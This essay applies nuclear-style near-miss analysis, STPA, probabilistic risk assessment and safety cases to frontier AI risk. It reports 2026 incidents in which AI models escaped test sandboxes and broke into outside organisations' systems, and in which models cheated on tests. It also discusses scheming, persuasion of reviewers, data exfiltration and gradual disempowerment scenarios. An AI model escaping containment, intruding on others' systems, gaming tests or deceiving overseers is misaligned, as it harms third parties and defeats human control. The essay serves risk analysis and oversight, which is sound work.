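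Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is roughly t / (t + s). A program that has run for ten years therefore has about a 50% chance of running for another ten. A 99.99% chance of getting through the next century would require about a million years without failure. An assessor can be that confident sooner only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

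There is only one civilisation, so an estimate of existential risk such as 0.01% has to rest on an argument about how the system works rather than on repeated tests. Leveson's school already relies mostly on such arguments. But an argument about known hazards can't reveal the ones the analyst forgot, while near misses sometimes can.

### How the nuclear industry uses near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realised their mistake in time, and the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted. Engineers could have learned most of what they needed from the first event, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

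The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, now looks systematically for precursors, which are events that would have led to severe core damage if more things had gone wrong. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, though an expert review had prompted the idea the year before.

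Accident precursor analysis starts with reports that nuclear plant operators have to file. Analysts screened out 141 of the 165 reports from 2024 and examined the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). For each event, they take the failures that happened as given, place them in a model of how accidents at the plant could unfold, and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as "significant" if it is at least one in a thousand.

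 For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator would fail to start once in 50 times, and staff would then fail to restore power in time once in 20, the conditional probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

Nobody was hurt and the reactor is undamaged, but the event is a significant precursor. If a country's 100 reactors had ten such events in a year, analysts would estimate, without waiting for a meltdown, a rate of 0.01 meltdowns a year, or one for every 10,000 years of reactor operation. In 1999 the NRC was using the programme to check whether it was meeting its goal of no more than one significant precursor a year.

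The method needs a clearly defined accident, a model of the ways to reach it, and operators who are required to report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that the method counts only events that might damage a reactor core, however worrying other events may be. The probabilities are only as accurate as the model, and no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, so the NRC has very few accidents to check them against.

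### The agents that left their test environments

AI developers also had near misses in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during cybersecurity tests in July, the company's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

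After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest case was in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed.

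One company's near miss thus led another to find its own, which is how learning from near misses is supposed to work. But the second company's cases were six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and they were found only because someone looked for them. Any count of AI near misses will depend heavily on how hard companies search.

OpenAI had warnings that it didn't act on. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission about two months before the breach was discovered. A monitoring tool raised an alarm in late June, and staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. As at Davis-Besse, the people who needed the information either didn't have it or didn't see what it meant.

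OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". To treat it as a precursor in the NRC's sense, an analyst would take the escape as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. For a permanent loss of control to follow, the AI model would also have to try to stay free, avoid being switched off, and gain the means to do lasting harm. Nobody has a credible way to estimate the probabilities of those steps, so the answer could be one in a hundred or one in a billion.

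The two companies' incidents may not be precursors of the same accident. OpenAI found that its models had been trying to cheat on their tests, and that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, and Claude mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. However, one of its models carried on after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it is judging its own product and was arranging an outside review. Both sets of incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, but only OpenAI's provide much evidence of what a model might do to escape.

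AI models also change much faster than reactors. A model's successor might be in use before analysts had worked out how likely the original was to cause a disaster after escaping. If Yudkowsky is right that a capable AI with a bad goal would behave well until it could win, the most dangerous systems will also have the fewest near misses.

### Who has to report

Until recently, the public learned of such events only if a company chose to disclose them. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report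 serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

These laws mainly cover incidents that cause harm. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 defines, three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that escapes and breaks into another company's computers might therefore not count if nobody is injured. The NRC's programme, by contrast, relies mostly on reports of events that hurt nobody.

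California also keeps the reports confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from the state's public records act. From January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The NRC, by contrast, has a public database of every precursor since the programme began (NRC). Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published details. An annual summary might have come too late or included too little information to prompt that review.

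In Europe, the dispute is over whether the law covers testing. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October 2026. As Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission may open formal investigations as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If they are right, the law does not cover the most useful near misses, those that happen before a model is released.

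Fines could also discourage companies from looking for near misses. Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose if it had never searched its records. American aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA. The regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they promptly report there. AI regulators could offer similar protection to companies that report near misses and still punish those that conceal them.

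### Catastrophes that arrive slowly

The one-chance argument assumes that a catastrophe is an event. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it that way, as a "single decisive event", but others think AI could do irreversible damage gradually.

Hendrycks's textbook applies the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's idea of "drift into failure" to existential risk from AI. An organisation drifts into failure when it makes many small changes that each seem harmless but together use up its margin of safety. In the textbook's example, competition leads an AI company to spend less on security, someone steals a powerful model, and a terrorist uses it to release a deadly pathogen. Hendrycks concludes that broad measures may work better than those aimed only at existential risk, because nobody can predict which combination of minor problems will be fatal.

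His example still ends with a sudden disaster. So does the "accumulative" hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which many lesser disruptions wear down society's resilience until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or its prospects. To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, she imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses, each of which could be manageable by itself, have made one another worse.

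If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that Kroll and colleagues want researchers to study are also early stages of an existential risk. People can observe these harms now, but they can't observe how close the collapse is. She leaves locating the critical thresholds to other research. A society that has survived nine shocks might be resilient, or it might be one shock from collapse. The textbook describes the same ambiguity in near misses at high reliability organisations, which could show either that their safeguards work or that they have been lucky.

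Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden final event. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and citizens who rely on state payments have less power to object. Businesses and countries that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens to them, and may not even be able to secure food and shelter.

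This could happen even if every AI system does what its operator asked. Similarly, in Leveson's reading, the Mars Polar Lander crashed even though each part met its specification.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that humanity as a whole would still have income after losing wages, because people would still own the companies, land and computers and could tax whatever AIs earned. According to the notes, a small group of owners and officials is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite successful alignment makes up about a tenth of the combined risk of that outcome and a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

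This is a strong objection to the claim about all of humanity, but it is less comforting to anyone outside the small group. In an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI advisers might not help people cooperate. Countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because cleverer negotiators may also find better ways to threaten each other. The author was unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable, and that uncertainty seems justified.

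According to the same notes, people can respond to a slow problem as it develops, when they will understand it better. The history of accidents only partly supports this. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer within a few years of the discovery of the hole over Antarctica, but NASA kept flying the shuttle despite the falling foam. Noticing a problem helps only if somebody has the power and a reason to fix it, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people gradually lose that power.

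Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also push back, through protests, strikes, new parties and laws, and this conflict might stop the decline or set off a different crisis. The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, though they expect AI-equipped police and armies to make them less effective. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and the outcome depends on it.

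### Why slow risks suit system safety better

Rasmussen's picture of organisations drifting towards the edge of what is safe fits these scenarios closely, and so does Leveson's theory, which treats safety as control that can weaken over time. An analyst could list the people and institutions that are supposed to keep an economy serving human needs, including voters, consumers, unions, courts and tax authorities. The analyst would then ask how each one acts, what it can observe and whether its picture of the situation is accurate. In these terms, Kulveit and colleagues predict that workers will lose a means of control when strikes stop mattering, and that governments will rely on a misleading measurement, since GDP could grow quickly while people's influence shrinks. Jedlička's objection can be restated as a question about which controllers are missing from the analyst's list.

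These safety models are much less useful in a sudden takeover, because control depends on observing a result and correcting it, and there may be no time for either. Analysts can still use system safety to examine what happened beforehand, such as the alarm in June that didn't stop OpenAI's test, but it can't help much once an AI has gained a decisive advantage.

In slow scenarios, there may be no accident to define. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control has no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Slow scenarios also pose a problem for Leveson's model, which relies on a higher level to restore control when a lower one fails, because there is no level above voters and governments if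 they are themselves losing control.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track signs such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that it's hard to say what a healthy value would be. Comparing countries could help. If some adopt AI in government much faster than others, researchers could check whether citizens of the faster adopters lose influence over policy sooner. Researchers would then have more than one trial to learn from, which a sudden catastrophe would not give them.

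### Do near misses predict anything?

Nobody can test directly whether near misses predict AI catastrophes, because there have been none. Researchers can test whether minor incidents predict more serious ones. They could grade incidents by how far they went:

1. A model tries something forbidden and a safeguard stops it.
2. It gets past the safeguard but does no damage.
3. It damages somebody else's systems.
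4. Its developer can't stop it for a day.

For each new model, researchers would count incidents of the first two grades per million test runs, searching equally hard at every company, and publish a prediction of how often the third would occur after release. If these predictions were more accurate than guesses based on the model's capability alone, near misses would help predict incidents at least one grade higher. They would be much less useful if serious incidents kept having causes that had never appeared in minor ones. The worst result would be if minor incidents became rarer and serious ones more common as models became more capable, since that pattern follows from Yudkowsky's argument.

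Researchers could test his argument more directly by training models to pursue a hidden goal in a simulated company and seeing whether each one gave itself away before it succeeded. By the rule of three, if 30 different models all did so, researchers could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of models trained that way would succeed without a near miss. If several succeeded without one, a clean safety record would be weak evidence that a similarly capable model was safe.

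## Have the methods been adopted along with the words?

If a clean safety record proves little about a capable AI, its developer has to look for hazards before anything goes wrong. Safety engineers have several methods for doing this, and people who borrow their vocabulary could borrow the methods too. Five things would show that AI researchers had done so:

1. They say which losses they want to prevent, and which constraints on the system would prevent them.
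2. They model the organisation as well as the AI.
3. Their analysis finds something that people would otherwise have missed.
4. Somebody with the power to change a decision sees the finding in time to use it.
5. They acknowledge what safety engineers still dispute among themselves.

New findings and changed decisions matter most, since an analyst can draw a detailed diagram of a company and learn nothing from it.

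### A borrowed diagram

Hendrycks and Mazeika came closest to borrowing a method when they printed a simplified version of one of Leveson's control structure diagrams. These diagrams show who controls whom, from regulators and managers down to the machinery, with instructions going down and reports coming back up. An analyst then asks of each link what would happen if the instruction were wrong or the report never arrived, but Hendrycks and Mazeika don't do this.

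Their worked example has a similar limitation. It lists what anomaly detection could do in the terms they have introduced: reveal new hazards, add nines of reliability, trigger a fail-safe, reduce alarm fatigue, and make inspections cheaper. Someone who starts with a remedy will mostly find its benefits. Starting with a loss would force the analyst to ask who receives the detector's alarms and whether that person can stop the system. Those questions mattered at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff let a test continue despite an alarm.

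Hendrycks and Mazeika name a loss, the permanent curtailment of humanity's potential, but derive no constraints from it. Their treatment of disputes within safety engineering is mixed. They warn readers about older methods that trace every accident to a root cause. But they also say that the borrowed concepts have let dozens of industries run dangerous systems "without catastrophes", and cite Leveson, although she has spent much of her career explaining catastrophes in those industries. They recommend nines of reliability without mentioning that Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety.

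A short guide for machine learning researchers didn't need to include a full hazard analysis. Without one, though, the diagram is only an illustration.

### Two explanations of accidents in one textbook

Hendrycks covers much more of the field in his textbook. He explains the Swiss cheese model, the bow tie and fault trees, then says that safety engineers largely consider them "overly simplistic and outdated", because they treat an accident as a line of events leading back to a root cause. One of his counterexamples is a feedback loop, which has no first event to call the root cause. A program ranks adverts by how many people click on them, but people click more on whatever is at the top, so an advert that starts there collects clicks that may keep it there.

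He prefers models that treat safety as a property of the whole system, including STAMP. On his account, a STAMP analyst models the organisation's safety controls, how they deteriorate, what operators need to know, and the political and cultural pressures on everyone's decisions. That would be a good outline for a study of an AI company, but the chapter doesn't include such a study, and it gives only a few lines to STPA, the method for carrying out the analysis. The review questions in AI Safety Book's *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, on the textbook's website, require students to explain why the older models don't suit sociotechnical systems, but students can answer them all without having tried an alternative.

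Two parts of the chapter also conflict. In a table comparing STAMP with older thinking, Hendrycks lists as outdated the assumption that major accidents happen when random events coincide. STAMP instead assumes that systems tend to drift towards higher risk. But his arithmetic, in which three layers each stop 90% of the danger, depends on the outdated assumption.

Suppose commercial pressure affects all three layers at once, so that each misses 10% of dangerous cases in a good year and 30% in a bad one. Then 0.1% of cases get past all three layers in a good year and 2.7% in a bad one. If half the years are bad, the average is 1.4%, whereas multiplying the layers' average miss rates of 20% gives only 0.8%. Of every 28 cases that get through, 27 do so in a bad year, so the company would gain most by finding out what makes a year bad. A STAMP analyst would ask about this, but multiplying the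 averages leaves it out.

Hendrycks criticises the Swiss cheese model without returning to the arithmetic, which he could have kept as an approximation for a stable organisation. He is more open about the dispute between Perrow's supporters and the high reliability researchers, which he calls unsettled. He gives several criticisms of high reliability theory but none of STAMP.

### How STPA works

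STPA has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is an AI agent sending secret data out of the company, the constraint is that it must not.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each instruction and what information comes back.
3. They ask when each instruction could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
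4. They work out why that might happen, considering faulty equipment, bad information, mistaken beliefs and pressure from managers.

The losses can be of any kind. Training slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) list four for an online service: loss of revenue, loss of trust in the brand, loss of legal compliance, and injury or death.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article published by the computing association USENIX, explains the method using a 2021 outage at Google. A Google program cuts the computing resources reserved for any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. A cut is unsafe if it leaves the service with less than it needs. Engineers had concentrated on how the program calculated its cuts, and understood less about the complicated usage measurements it relied on. In 2021 those measurements were far too low for a critical service,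 so the program, working as designed, scheduled a large cut. It waited several weeks to give people time to object, but nobody had set it up to notify them, and the cut caused a major outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss also report that Google's engineers have used STPA to find and fix hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused outages, which is harder than explaining an old outage. Each analysis took a matter of engineer-weeks. Theo Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, likewise says in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that applying it during design prevented major incidents. All three are enthusiasts describing their own work, but in their accounts the method finds problems and changes what engineers build. In these cases, Google uses STPA to keep its services running, not to decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

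### Analysing an AI developer

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a scenario that Korbak and colleagues had published earlier that year. In it, an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness does research inside an AI company, under the supervision of automated monitors and human reviewers. Mylius listed six losses for the company and concentrated on the theft of its secrets. One of the instructions in the control structure is the order to shut the agent down, which could be unsafe in four ways:

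| Problem with the shutdown order | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent keeps running while it sends data out |
| Wrong | Staff stop the agent when it has done nothing |
| Late | Staff find an attempted theft but wait before acting |
| Too long | The agent stays off after staff have dealt with the problem |

Stopping the agent needlessly or for too long wastes the company's research time, which is another of the six losses. Listing these errors beside the dangerous ones is useful because staff who have been blamed for a false alarm may hesitate at the next alarm.

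To explain how the shutdown could come late, Mylius describes a team that detects an attempted theft during an urgent project. Research managers want to finish, the security staff don't have the authority to overrule them, and everyone convinces themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. Another scenario combines a technical cause with a human one, in which the agent has a way to communicate with its reviewer and the reviewer is open to persuasion. Testing the model alone could show that it was persuasive, but not that the company had given it access to a reviewer it could persuade.

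It is less clear that STPA was needed to find these problems. Mylius doesn't claim that it was, and Korbak and colleagues hadn't meant their own list to be exhaustive. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already warned that competition leads teams to ignore troubling signs. STPA also identifies which decision this pressure might distort and who would need more authority, which is enough to suggest a remedy.

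A fairer test would have two teams analyse the same system with different methods. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes such a test, which Jamal and colleagues carried out at a fertiliser plant in 2022. One team used HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry, to look for deviations from the intended design, such as a pipe with no flow. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, used STPA and found the flaw in less than half the time, with less than half as many people.

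This was one flaw at one plant, and Leveson, who created STAMP, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. An AI company could run its own comparison, using an incident that it hasn't made public and giving both teams only the documents that existed before the incident.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a whole organisation in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They built a model of a generic AI developer from companies' safety frameworks, other public documents and regulations, and applied three methods to it: STPA; FRAM, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can gradually add up to danger; and STECA, which checks a design on paper for missing controls. Using STECA, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

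The documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail, but gave much less detail on who sets the rules that these enforce. Several important jobs had no named owner, including assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting an AI's use. Somebody had the authority to expand an AI's use temporarily before an audit, but the documents named nobody with the authority to reduce it.

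Testing a model would not have revealed that gap. However, Carlucci and colleagues combined documents from several sources, so the gap might not exist at any particular company. A company might also have assigned the job to someone without saying so publicly. They accept both limits and treat each gap as something developers should disclose. They also say different analysts could reasonably draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

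The system they analyze includes only the company. They list the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, but treat the loss of human control over the planet as a matter for a larger system, with society as the stakeholder. They define their losses and constraints properly, but because of this boundary they leave out human extinction.

No one has reported that either study changed a decision. Mylius proposed a cheap trial in which a company would ask one or two people to analyse a single threat, compare their results with its existing list of hazards, and record the cost. A year later, Carlucci and colleagues were still working from public documents, and no leading developer appears to have announced such a trial.

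### Probabilities without a record

Unlike STPA, probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a loss is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large example in 1975, using fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches each time a protection works or fails. Analysts first have to list the ways a system can fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), this makes the method a poor fit for AI systems that people use in open-ended ways, unless it is changed substantially.

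Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose such changes in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors look for hazards in an AI's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible paths from the AI to the harm, and from the harm back to the AI. Then they place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, such as a power of ten. A workbook combines the results into a report card and records the assumptions behind them.

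Broad bands suit a subject with so little data, but the uncertainty grows quickly when analysts multiply them. If a path to catastrophe has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the whole path has a probability anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. The NRC uses those two figures as its thresholds for a precursor and a significant precursor at a nuclear plant, so an analyst couldn't tell whether the danger was barely worth recording or among the most serious.

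Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto is one of them. They also consider Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. A network can represent a bad year that weakens every layer of defence, which simply multiplying probabilities can't do. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and a full model needs one for every combination of an event's causes. For an event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, that means 1,024 probabilities.

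Carlucci and colleagues decided against using probabilities for loss of control. They found no established way to divide it into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave. Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful, but after a workshop with 22 experts they reported no consensus on the best current method. No developer appears to have published a release decision based on either the workbook or a Bayesian network.

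### Safety cases

AI developers have gone further with safety cases. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this works only if the researchers also adopt those industries' practices. Engineers there start the safety case at the beginning of a project and revise it until the system goes out of service, whereas AI researchers mostly write one for a finished model, arguing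 that tests haven't found anything too dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of work engineers did throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that work. The equivalent for AI would include decisions about training, such as whether to let a model learn about biological weapons.

Safety engineers have had trouble with safety cases too. Leveson gives the example of a British military Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that its assessors had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous features in its design. Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, saying that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant for collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They and Greenblatt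 may not disagree much about what companies should do.

The best public example comes from Google DeepMind, which argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company said a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and some awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini didn't have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after examining the argument for about a day a week over three months.

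The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument but doubted its premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure depended on stealth. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is a loss of over $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, which is enough to challenge the premise.

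The reviewers also wanted to see a hazard analysis and a description of the system, including what tools the model had and which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use it. Google DeepMind had published neither. It may have done this work privately. If it didn't, a lack of expertise wouldn't justify the omission, because other Google engineers already use STPA on the company's servers. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

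Other companies would also struggle to use it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a customer that wants to rely on Google DeepMind's argument when building its own product. The argument covers use inside Google and relies on assumptions about oversight there, so little of it applies to a product with different users and supervision. Suppliers in other safety-critical industries give customers evidence about a component to use in their own safety analysis.

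Developers may soon have to connect such arguments to decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice calls for a report on each model in which the company explains why it decided to release it. An outside reader could then check whether a hazard analysis was among the reasons.

### How much other industries use them

Most safety professionals don't use systemic methods of investigating accidents either, so it would be unfair to expect AI companies to use them. For *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, Underwood (2013) interviewed 42 safety professionals to find out why these methods were popular with researchers but not yet widespread in industry. He also had six trainee investigators apply STAMP to a simulated accident. They found it hard to use, and its diagrams didn't meet their needs. Researchers had contributed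 to the gap by describing the systems approach unclearly and inconsistently.

Practitioners used the Swiss cheese model more than any other method. Underwood analysed a British train derailment with a version of that model and with two systemic methods, including STAMP, and concluded that the Swiss cheese version could also support a systemic analysis. Hendrycks's view that the model is outdated therefore fits researchers' opinions better than investigators' practice. Underwood's analysis also suggests that an AI company could learn a good deal from a simpler method if it looked carefully for the management decisions behind each hole in its defences.

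Underwood's findings are from 2013 and concern past accidents. Leveson wrote in 2026 that aviation, defence and car companies now use STPA widely to prevent accidents, while chemical companies still mostly use HAZOP. HAZOP is also a systematic method, with trained teams and a set procedure. Mylius found that AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way to look for hazards. AI companies can point to other industries to justify not using STPA, but not to justify having no systematic method.

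The pace of AI development is part of the explanation. One of the people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had designed a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another interviewee said that as soon as a review was finished, it was time to start again. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes having language models do some of the work of STPA, with people checking the critical steps. This could make frequent reviews practical, though a language model might overlook the same hazards as the AI it was analysing.

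Regulation may affect adoption more than convenience does. Martelaro and colleagues found that formal hazard analysis was used mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. The EU's code of practice now requires developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define that term, so a company could satisfy the wording with whatever it already does. Regulators could ask more specifically for the list of losses, the names of the people who can stop a release, and an example of a decision that the analysis changed.
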